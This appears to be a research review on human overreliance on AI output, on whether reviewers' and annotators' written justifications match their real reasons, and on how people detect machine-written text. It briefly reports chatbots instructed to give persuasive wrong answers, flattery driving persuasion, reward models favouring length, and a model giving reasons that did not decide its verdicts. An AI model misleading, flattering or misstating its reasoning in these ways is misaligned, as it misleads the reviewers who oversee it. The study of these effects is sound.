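|---|---|---|
| For the answer | +0.47 and +0.45 | −0.26 and −0.44 |
| Against the answer | −0.49 and −0.45 | −1.39 and −1.08 |
| Both | +0.05 and −0.17 | −0.75 and −0.65 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Surprisingly, an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who see someone defend an obvious answer may infer that it is less certain than they had thought. Showing both arguments removed most of the increase for wrong answers, but it also made people doubt right ones. An organisation that gives its reviewers a machine-written critique of each output could therefore get fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

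The experiment shows that model-written arguments influence judgements, but the raters judged plausibility, not whether an output was safe to use, and some may have changed their ratings for sensible reasons. Palta and colleagues also did not ask the raters to explain their ratings, so the experiment does not show whether they would have mentioned the arguments' influence in a note.

### Cognitive surrender

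Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from giving a limited task to a tool, such as a calculator, while still thinking about the result. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra sample. Each participant answered seven reasoning puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. Those with access to a chatbot could ask it for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

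In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. In the chatbot group, accuracy was 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. When participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

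The 79.8% probably overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, and people who worked alone answered incorrectly more than half the time. Some participants who "followed" the chatbot may have made the same mistake themselves and taken its answer as confirmation. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat.

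A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They made more mistakes, but those who consulted the chatbot were about as likely to follow its wrong answers as those with more time. A third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, against 20.0% in the comparison group. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment does not show which helped.

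*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that feedback affects how often wrong answers persuade people. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the experiments found no reliable difference between the two assistants. Many reviewers work without such feedback. For example, a letting agent who approves a wrong notice period may not learn of the mistake until the tenant moves out a year later, if at all.

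Participants in both sets of experiments could check the AI's answer only against their own reasoning. A lease reviewer who opens the lease can also check the answer against the document, so she should find it easier to resist a wrong one.

### Signs of deference in a note

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude. On that view, the best evidence of deference is a reviewer's record on outputs known to be wrong. A reviewer's note is weaker, indirect evidence, but it is often all an organisation has kept. The studies above suggest several signs to look for.

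| Sign | Example | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the output's wording | "Approved, the tenant must give 60 days' notice before moving out" | Inferred |
| Cites only evidence that the output supplies | "Approved, the quoted clause supports the 60 days" | Inferred from comments in Wen and colleagues. Palta and colleagues tested the effect of such arguments on ratings, but not on notes |
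| Praises tone or structure | "Approved, logical and well organised" | Inferred from comments in Wen and colleagues |
| Expresses high confidence but mentions no outside check | "Definitely correct" | Partly tested. Shaw and Nave found that access to AI raised confidence, but did not study notes |
| Gives a very short reason | "Fine" | Predicted by Shaw and Nave, who did not measure it |

None of these studies tested whether notes with a given sign accompany more false acceptances than notes without it. Praise of tone may be a warning sign because style can influence a verdict without improving the content. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users mistake polish for reliability, and other research has linked length and assertiveness to people's preferences. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although a reviewer is unlikely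 to write that the output flattered her. Shaw and Nave did not vary the chatbot's style, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

Confidence has the most direct evidence, but it is an ambiguous sign. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. Still, those who were more confident in a particular answer were somewhat more likely to be correct. People may also hide their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Brevity is an even weaker sign, because the length of a justification did not distinguish invented reasons from genuine ones in Wu's swap test.

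Careful reviewers will show some of these signs too. If a summary correctly gives the notice period as 30 days, a reviewer will write "30 days" whether she checked clause 14.2 or copied the figure from the summary. Overlap with the output is therefore weak evidence of copying when the output is right. A correct detail that the summary leaves out is better evidence of checking. If the reviewer adds that clause 14.2 also requires written notice, and it does, she or someone whose work she copied must have looked at the lease.

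An organisation could test the signs on its own reviewers' notes by planting errors, as researchers did with the doctors who missed mistakes in AI-drafted replies. A letting agency, for example, could put a wrong figure in 100 lease summaries and add an invented supporting quotation to half of them. After removing any words that reveal the verdicts from the notes, it could ask someone who does not know the verdicts to mark which notes cite evidence from outside the summary. The agency could then compare how often reviewers wrongly accepted a summary when their notes cited such evidence and when they did not. It would also need to mark notes on correct summaries, because a sign that appears just as often when reviewers are right would be useless as a warning.

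## Written justifications in preference datasets

The chip maker NVIDIA has published tens of thousands of reasons that people gave for preferring one model's answer to another's. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes the earlier of its two datasets, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. Nobody swapped the answers after the annotators chose, so a reader can't tell whether an annotator would defend an answer she had rejected. But there are enough choices for researchers to work out which features of the answers predict what annotators prefer, then check whether annotators mention those features in their reasons.

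### How NVIDIA collected the justifications

For HelpSteer2, the data-labelling company Scale AI gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators, who worked independently. They rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in a text box. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. NVIDIA gave them little guidance on writing the explanation but a good deal on choosing the better answer. It told them to put following the prompt's instructions first, then factual correctness, formatting and clarity, and required them to search the internet if they were unsure of a fact.

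*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and coding questions, and the company Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people again judged each pair, but they now had to justify their choice in one or two sentences totalling 10 to 50 words. The guidelines ruled out vague statements, lists and text copied from an AI system.

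The guidelines also told annotators to leave out any links they had used for fact-checking. This kept the justifications tidy but removed the easiest evidence that annotators had checked a claim. If an annotator writes that an answer gives the wrong date, a reader can't tell whether she looked the date up or relied on memory.

For both datasets, the researchers kept the three judgements of each pair that were closest together. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, which removed 10% of pairs from HelpSteer2. As a result, agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect agreement. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model, but it can discard the judgement of the only annotator who noticed an error. In HelpSteer2, the researchers also removed the 7.6% of justifications in which the annotator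 never said which answer was better.

### What annotators mentioned

For each attribute, Wang and colleagues counted the justifications that contained at least one related keyword. The keywords for correctness included "accurate" and "wrong", and those for verbosity included "concise" and "detailed".

| | HelpSteer3, all | Science | Code | Multilingual | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 215 | 223 | 247 | 144 | 483 |
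| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 10.5% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 17.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low multilingual figures and the high HelpSteer2 figures to the length of the justifications, since a longer justification has more chances to contain a keyword. The verbosity figures are surprising because, under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, length should normally matter only when two answers were otherwise tied. Some annotators may have ignored this. Others probably used words such as "details" to complain about missing content, which is a matter of completeness, not verbosity.

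The keywords all come from the 500 most common words in the justifications, so they miss many reasons, especially specific ones, which tend to use rare words. A keyword count would miss the lease reviewer's note "Rejected, clause 14.2 says 30 days", which is about correctness, but would credit "Clear and accurate, approved" with two attributes even though it gives no evidence for either.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also had a language model read each justification and decide which attributes it discussed. The model found correctness in 61.4% of justifications and verbosity in 23.6%, while keyword counting found them in 12.9% and 4.0%. However, the keyword figures for HelpSteer2 in the table above, which come from the later paper, are higher than even the language model's. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much keyword counting missed in this dataset.

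According to the language model's analysis, only 5.9% of justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 0.3% mentioned an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators who knew that correctness ranked above style had a reason to write about correctness even if style had swayed them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to look at annotators' choices as well as their justifications.

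### Fitting a model to the choices

A researcher looking for the drivers of people's choices can adapt the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the difference between two answers' scores with a weighted sum of measurable differences:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × formatting + b₃ × confidence + b₄ × accuracy

Here "length" means how much longer A is than B, and likewise for the other features. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation across all pairs makes the weights b₁ to b₄ comparable. A statistics program finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. The constant b₀ allows for a habit of choosing the answer in A's position. HelpSteer2's annotators, for instance, preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

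Suppose a letting agency fits this model to its reviewers' choices between pairs of lease summaries. In one pair, summary A is longer, better formatted and more confident than summary B, but less accurate. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Weight | A minus B | Contribution to z | Notes that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 | 25% |
| Formatting | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 | 15% |
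| Confidence of tone | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | 2% |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 60% |

If b₀ is zero, z is 0.8 and a reviewer has a 69% chance of choosing A. If both summaries sounded equally confident, z would be 0 and the chance would fall to 50%. Tone has the largest weight, but reviewers rarely mention it.

The agency should count mentions of a feature only in pairs that differ on it, since reviewers have no reason to mention tone when both summaries have the same tone. It could also fit the model separately to the choices that reviewers explained by citing accuracy. If those notes are faithful, accuracy should have more weight in those choices than in the others.

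### Confident wording and factual errors

Accuracy is the hardest of these features to measure, and annotators' ratings of it are a poor substitute for checking the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed why, using the models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked outputs for ten kinds of error, while another rated overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. In a statistical model fitted to see which errors lowered the quality ratings, refusing to answer lowered them most, and factual errors had much less effect.

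In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the outputs themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

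An annotator may therefore sincerely write "more accurate" about an answer that is only more confident, like the evaluators who believed invented quotations. If the researcher used her accuracy ratings in the model, it would give accuracy some of the weight that belongs to tone, and her reason would appear to match her choice. Someone has to check the facts independently to reveal the influence of tone.

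Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad overall impression could affect judgements of accuracy. They included some answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators marked more factual errors in these, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that annotators disliked the irrelevant answers and so assumed they had other faults, much as students who disliked Nisbett and Wilson's teacher found his accent irritating.

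### Drivers that nobody listed in advance

Anyone who fits such a model has to choose the features first and may leave out one that matters. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used software to find the features. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network learned to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. A language model put each feature into words, and the researchers fitted a logistic model like the one above, holding answer length constant.

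They applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where the public votes between models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, but annotators in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, marked down definitive opinions by the same amount. So an organisation can't assume its reviewers prefer confident outputs just because reviewers elsewhere did.

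One dataset, Community Alignment, included written explanations, which the software had not used. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these with the features that applied to each pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, against 33.3% when they substituted features that did not apply. This suggests that annotators named real differences between the answers. It is weaker evidence that those differences decided their choices, because a feature applies to a pair if the two answers differ on it, whether or not it affected the choice. The researchers also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their method was unlikely to detect correctness. The comparison therefore can't test correctness, one of the reasons that HelpSteer annotators gave most often.

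Researchers can also have a language model infer the reason from the choice. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) did this with votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and extracted preferences such as conciseness. These reasons are plausible, but they are still the model's guesses about why people voted as they did.

### Features that predict a choice without causing it

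A feature can predict choices merely because it tends to accompany something people care about. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 2,500 pairs from a reward model's training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add jargon, and rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions in each comparison were rewrites. People preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9% of these pairs. Perhaps well-informed answers usually contain more technical terms, and people like the information but not the terms. The two sets of choices came from different people and questions, though, and rewriting may have made the jargon more noticeable.

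Length can mislead in the same way. In similar tests, people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. Outside such tests, a longer answer often contains something useful. A reviewer might choose the longer of two lease summaries because it includes the penalty clause, and give that as her reason. If the agency's model included word count but not coverage of the lease, it would give the weight to length, and her accurate note would look like an excuse. Adding a rough measure of coverage would only partly solve the problem, because word count can be measured exactly and would still pick up some of the effect of coverage.

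In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, raters who saw no scoring guide chose between two replies to a distressed person and explained their choice. The researchers sorted phrases from the explanations, such as "names the feeling", into a shared set of themes, then statistically removed from these themes whatever was associated with a reply's length, wordiness or position. This guards against mistaking a side effect of length for a reason, but it also understates the importance of any real reason associated with length.

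When human raters and language-model judges in *HEART* preferred the same reply, their explanations agreed on 68% of themes, counting themes that both omitted. Two judges who each mentioned a theme at random in 20% of their explanations would also agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68), so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the themes were. Even a much higher figure would show only that people and models explain their choices similarly, and both could be leaving out what influenced them.

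A better test of a stated reason is whether it helps predict the same person's later choices. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), software inferred a preference from each choice, such as a liking for emotional films, and participants could remove or correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, these changes improved predictions of choices the software had not yet been given. People evidently knew something about their preferences that was missing from the recorded choices, at least when they had suggestions to react to.

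Free-text justifications were less useful in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and another to name only the better answer. The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on a standard test, and the other scored 90.0. The first model may have learned to write poor justifications, so its lower score doesn't show that the annotators' reasons were false.

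Bharadwaj and colleagues could have used their data to test written reasons more directly. They told crowdworkers that they would reject submissions without detailed justifications, but they analysed only the choices. If two versions of an answer contain the same facts, anyone who prefers the longer one for being "more accurate" has given a false reason. Someone would first have to check that the facts do match, because lengthening an answer can add claims. In one of the paper's examples, "regular exercise" became at least 30 minutes of activity a day. A letting agency could write its own pairs, such as a hedged summary and a confident one that both give the same 30-day notice period. If a reviewer chose the confident summary "because it gets the notice period right", the agency would know that the notice period could not have been a good reason for her choice.

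## Readers who explain why a text looks machine-written

Researchers who collect texts by people and language models know who wrote each one, so they have a correct answer to check readers' reasons against, which most choices in preference datasets lack. When they ask readers to guess the author and explain the guess, they can see whether a reason accompanied a correct guess and, across many texts, whether reasons of that kind usually do. Guessing the author is not the same as reviewing, since a machine-written summary may be accurate and a human one wrong, but the same method can be used to test reviewers' reasons.

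### Five experts and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to judge whether a person or a model had written 300 nonfiction articles, split into five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, readers gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages they had used as clues and explained their verdict in a paragraph. The researchers did not tell them which verdicts were right.

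The four non-experts rarely or never used language models for writing, while the five experts did so at least once a week. Four of the experts edited, proofread or wrote for a living, and the fifth taught languages. Both groups of readers read the first batch.

| First batch | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called machine-written | about 52% | 3–4% |
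| Average confidence | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The non-experts did little better than chance but were almost as confident as the experts. Only the experts read the other four batches, in which the machine-written articles came from different models or had been rewritten to disguise their origin. The five experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

### What the readers cited

Both groups wrote about vocabulary, grammar and tone, but they drew different conclusions from them.

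| Cue | Non-experts' rule | Experts' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Fancy" or rare words suggest a machine | Particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", suggest a machine |
| Grammar | Correct grammar suggests a person | Small errors suggest a person |
| Tone | A neutral tone suggests a machine | Constant optimism, especially in the conclusion, suggests a machine |

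The experts were right about grammar, and the non-experts' rule about neutral tone led them to label many human-written texts as machine-written. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. GPT-4o produced these figures by sorting all 1,500 explanations into the researchers' categories. Two of the researchers had first sorted 25 explanations by hand, and they adjusted GPT-4o's instructions until its sorting matched theirs on most of the 25. That is a light check, and the percentages also include explanations of wrong verdicts.

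Some explanations were specific enough for anyone to check. One expert objected that an article had called a backflip a "quad axel", which is a different jump. Another had noticed that models keep giving invented people the same names, and praised a human-written article with "bonus points for none of them being named Emily". An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Other explanations were vaguer. One expert felt that an article was "slightly artificial" but could find no clear clue, and some skilled labellers have the same difficulty.

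Experts also reached wrong verdicts from accurate observations. Annotator 3 took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. This caused few errors while the machine-written articles were formal, and Annotator 3 caught at least 86.7% of them in each of the first three batches. But OpenAI's o1-pro, which wrote the machine-written articles in the last two batches, often used contractions and colloquialisms. Annotator 3 caught 16.7% of its articles in the fourth batch and none in the fifth, and mentioned formality in most of the explanations. When experts mistook human writing for machine writing, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve".

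Each expert favoured different clues. One noticed names, for instance, and another noticed whether quotations sounded natural. Russell and colleagues think this variety explains why the majority vote did so well. The vote's only failure, on an o1-pro article about a possible hidden planet, supports this explanation. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues of either kind in that article.

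The fifth batch came close to an erasure test of the experts' stated reasons. Russell and colleagues had paid the experts to list the signs they looked for, then told o1-pro to avoid everything on the combined list. Four of the five experts still caught between 86.7% and 100% of its articles. They could have done so by using the signs that remained, because o1-pro did not remove every sign, and it introduced a new one by giving too many people titles such as "Dr." They might also have relied on something they had not listed, as people who choose between answers can respond to features they never name.

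### Popular cues and accurate cues

Readers without this experience may share a rule that doesn't work. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read profiles from dating, freelancing and home-rental sites, mixed with imitations by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models are long out of date, so the accuracy in the main experiments (50–52%) is now less useful than the pattern of mistakes. Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance (0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Since they were right only about half the time, Jakesch and colleagues concluded that participants must have shared some false rules.

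Participants explained one of their judgements halfway through the study. In a sample of 800 explanations, 40% referred to content, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. One participant decided that a profile was human because its writer travelled with his wife and son. Jakesch and colleagues did not assume that these explanations were faithful, so they measured features of the profiles and fitted two statistical models, one to predict which profiles participants would suspect were machine-written and the other to predict which actually were.

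These models estimate the two quantities needed to judge a cue: *cue use*, which is how often or how strongly readers rely on it, and *cue validity*, which is how well it predicts the right answer. The table shows how the odds changed when a profile had more of each feature.

| Feature | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
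| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Family words | −9% | No reliable difference |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No reliable difference |

Participants gave repetition too little weight, took grammatical errors and contractions as evidence of the wrong kind of author, and relied on family stories, which did not help identify the author. A simple rule based on whether other people had marked a profile as repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8% of the time.

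An example with invented numbers shows how a popular cue can be worthless. Suppose readers judge 100 human-written and 100 machine-written profiles.

| | Mentions family | Repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations that cite it | 40% | 3% |
| Human-written profiles with the feature | 30 | 2 |
| Machine-written profiles with the feature | 30 | 10 |
| Verdict that readers draw from it | Human | Machine |
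| How often that verdict is right | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

Readers who call every family profile human will agree on all 60 and be wrong about half of them. Repetition is a far better guide, but it appears in only 12 of the 200 profiles, so a reader who relied on it alone would have to guess on the other 188. Its value also depends on how common machine-written profiles are. If only 100 of 1,000 profiles were machine-written, the same rates would give 10 repetitive machine-written profiles and 18 repetitive human ones, and a reader who called the repetitive ones machine-written would usually be wrong.

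The em dash, often taken as a sign of machine writing, has a similar weakness. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after language models became widely available, reaching almost one in five in 2025. Even if models caused the entire rise, about a third of the 2025 preprints with an em dash would have had one anyway. The increase strongly suggests that writing habits changed, but an em dash is poor evidence of who wrote a particular paper.

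### More recent tests

Readers do somewhat better in an open online quiz about hotel reviews, though its participants choose to take part. Lancaster University's *Text editions* gives an average accuracy of 64.8% for 7,066 attempts by July 2026. Participants rate their confidence before and after the quiz, and before seeing their score, they explain which cues they used. According to Lancaster University's *Original editions*, they mention fluency, blandness and a lack of specific detail, but human reviews can have all of these features and models can avoid them. The July figures don't show how well confidence or any cue predicted accuracy.

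*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people could not distinguish news by six models, the newest of them GPT-4o, from news by human writers. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which weakens this evidence by leaving few human ones for comparison. The reported totals also conflict, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made over 5,000 judgements, not 2,318. Participants moved sliders and gave no reasons, so the study cannot show which cues misled them. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) reports that readers often took emotion as a sign of a human author, and that such cues in machine-written diabetes advice misled them.

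Language models can now do the same task and explain their verdicts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the latest models match a leading trained detector when given a simple prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. To test this, they changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of Claude's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they simply repeated the prompt. The date was a plausible reason but had rarely decided the verdict. The same edit changed 30 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, so that model depended on dates to some extent.

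### True observations and false rules

A reason for a verdict usually combines an observation with a rule. Annotator 3 observed that an article used contractions, and the rule was that machines seldom use them. People tend to write down only the observation. A supervisor can confirm it by looking at the text, but she needs many texts whose origin is known to test the rule.

Suppose a lease reviewer writes "Approved, every figure has a clause number beside it". Her note is specific and true, and it may accurately describe how she decided. But if the model is as likely to attach a clause number to a wrong figure as to a right one, her observation is no reason to trust the summary. The letting agency could check this by taking old summaries with known errors and comparing the error rates of those with and without clause numbers. It wouldn't need that comparison to assess the note "Rejected,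 clause 14.2 says 30 days", because the clause directly contradicts the summary.

If a second reviewer approves the summary for the same reason, the agency learns little more. Both reviewers may have picked up the rule from the same colleague, or the rule may seem obvious to both, just as many of Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought it obvious that only people write about their families. Two approvals are more reassuring when the reviewers cite different evidence in their notes, provided each kind of evidence has some validity.

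### Practice, feedback and selection

Russell and colleagues' experts had more practice than the non-experts and gave better reasons, but the researchers had also selected them for accuracy. One of the first five readers did almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited another ten frequent users of language models with backgrounds in writing or editing and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed and read the rest of the first batch, where four scored at least 90% and joined the panel. The other six had similar experience but did not qualify.

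The comparison on the first batch therefore favors the experts, who had qualified on those same articles. The later batches are a fairer test, and the experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of those 240 articles. Russell and colleagues looked for the upper limit of human performance and found people close to it. They did not show that regular use of a language model would make an ordinary reader an expert.

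The evidence that feedback helps is better. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half saw the right answer after each pair. They averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for the others, and they improved as they went along. Because the groups were random, the difference is unlikely to come from who was in each one.

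Participants found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Feedback also made them rely on this assumption less. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident, and a few were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a bad strategy.

Feedback doesn't always help. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told half of the participants whether each answer was right, and accuracy stayed at 51.2%. Their participants saw 12 profiles one at a time. The Czech participants saw 17 pairs, with both authors labelled after each answer, which probably made the differences easier to learn. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training in earlier research raised accuracy only to about 55%.

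Russell and colleagues' experts may have had a kind of feedback at work, since people who edit a model's drafts know that a model wrote them. Milička and colleagues found that frequent users of language models were no better than other people at recognizing machine-written text, but they asked about general use, not editing. Selection and feedback could both have contributed to the experts' skill, and the study of 300 articles cannot separate their effects.

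Milička and colleagues inferred people's rules from their choices and did not ask for written reasons. A letting agency could test both choices and reasons by giving all its reviewers the same practice summaries, showing a random half of the reviewers the errors after each verdict, and then comparing the two groups' notes on new summaries.

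## Labellers who had to show their evidence

A letting agency needs many old summaries with known errors to test a reviewer's rule of thumb. A quotation is much quicker to check, because anyone can look for the words in the lease. Two groups of researchers have asked labellers to support each judgement. One group asked for a passage from the source. The other asked for an explanation, and had labellers reassess their own explanations at least a month later. The labellers judged web pages and pairs of sentences, not model output, but an organisation could use the same procedures with its reviewers.

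### Copying out the passage

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge web pages for search-engine research. Workers read what an imaginary searcher wanted, such as information on adopting a dog, and rated a page from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In one version of the task they gave only a rating, and in the other they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, each earning 5 cents a page. A rating counted as accurate if it matched official assessors' judgment of whether the page was relevant at all.

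| Version of the task | One worker | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 84% |
| Rating and passage | 80% | 92% |
| Rating and passage, after discarding workers whose passages overlapped little with anyone else's | n/a | 96% |

The improvement from 65% to 80% did not depend on anyone reading the passages. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a believable passage for a random rating takes at least as much effort as judging the page properly, and that workers may also have feared being caught. The extra step added little time once workers were used to it. Those who had judged at least 20 pages averaged 29 seconds with the passage and 27 without.

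However, workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and both versions paid the same, so some careless workers may have avoided the one that required more work. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, compared experienced and inexperienced workers using the 43% of the data that hadn't been lost. Accuracy was higher in both groups when workers had to supply a passage, by 15.5 and 13.2 percentage points. Experience therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but differences in how careful the workers were still might.

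A quotation also supports a verdict of "relevant" better than one of "not relevant". Kutlu and colleagues point out that one relevant passage shows that a page is relevant, but an irrelevant passage doesn't rule out relevant text elsewhere on the page. Workers who had to justify "not relevant" often copied a passage that summed up the page's main subject. One worker, judging a page for someone who wanted a radio programme's website, copied an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player, and others wrote "N/A".

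Clause 14.2 is enough to prove that a lease summary with a 60-day notice period is wrong. But no single clause can prove that a summary is right, because the summary may get another figure wrong or leave out a penalty clause. An agency that wants evidence for approvals could ask for a quotation for each important fact, such as the rent, the deposit and the notice period, though this would take longer than 29 seconds.

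The form should also accept only text from the lease, which software can check. A reviewer who pasted in the summary's sentence about 60 days, or a quotation the model had invented, would then get an error message. Letting a model pick out the supporting clause in advance would save time but is risky. In an experiment with 1,337 crowd workers, *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that good highlighting could speed up decisions but bad highlighting could make them less accurate.

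Copied text in a justification is only weak evidence of its quality. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers checked public statements about COVID-19, chose a web page as evidence and wrote a justification. They copied text from the chosen page in 54% of the justifications. Workers tended to copy more for statements they judged correctly, but the differences were small.

### Comparing two people's passages

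McDonnell and colleagues expected accurate workers to choose similar passages, so they used overlap to decide whose ratings to keep. For each page, software calculated the share of matching characters in every pair of passages. The highest share, rounded down to the nearest 10%, became the cutoff, and the software kept every worker whose passage matched another worker's at least that well. The remaining workers' ratings were then counted as votes.

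Suppose workers A and B rate a page relevant and copy passages that match by 74%. Workers C, D and E rate it not relevant and copy three unrelated passages. A simple vote gives "not relevant" by three to two. With a 70% threshold, the overlap rule keeps only A and B and gives "relevant".

If the page does contain what the searcher wanted, the rule has kept the right answer even though three people missed it. But if A and B misread the same eye-catching paragraph, the rule has removed the three people who were right. They had no reason to copy the same passage, since nothing on the page could prove them right. Workers could also enter a stock sentence if the text had not helped them decide. Two workers who did so would match perfectly, and the rule could keep them while removing a colleague who had found real evidence.

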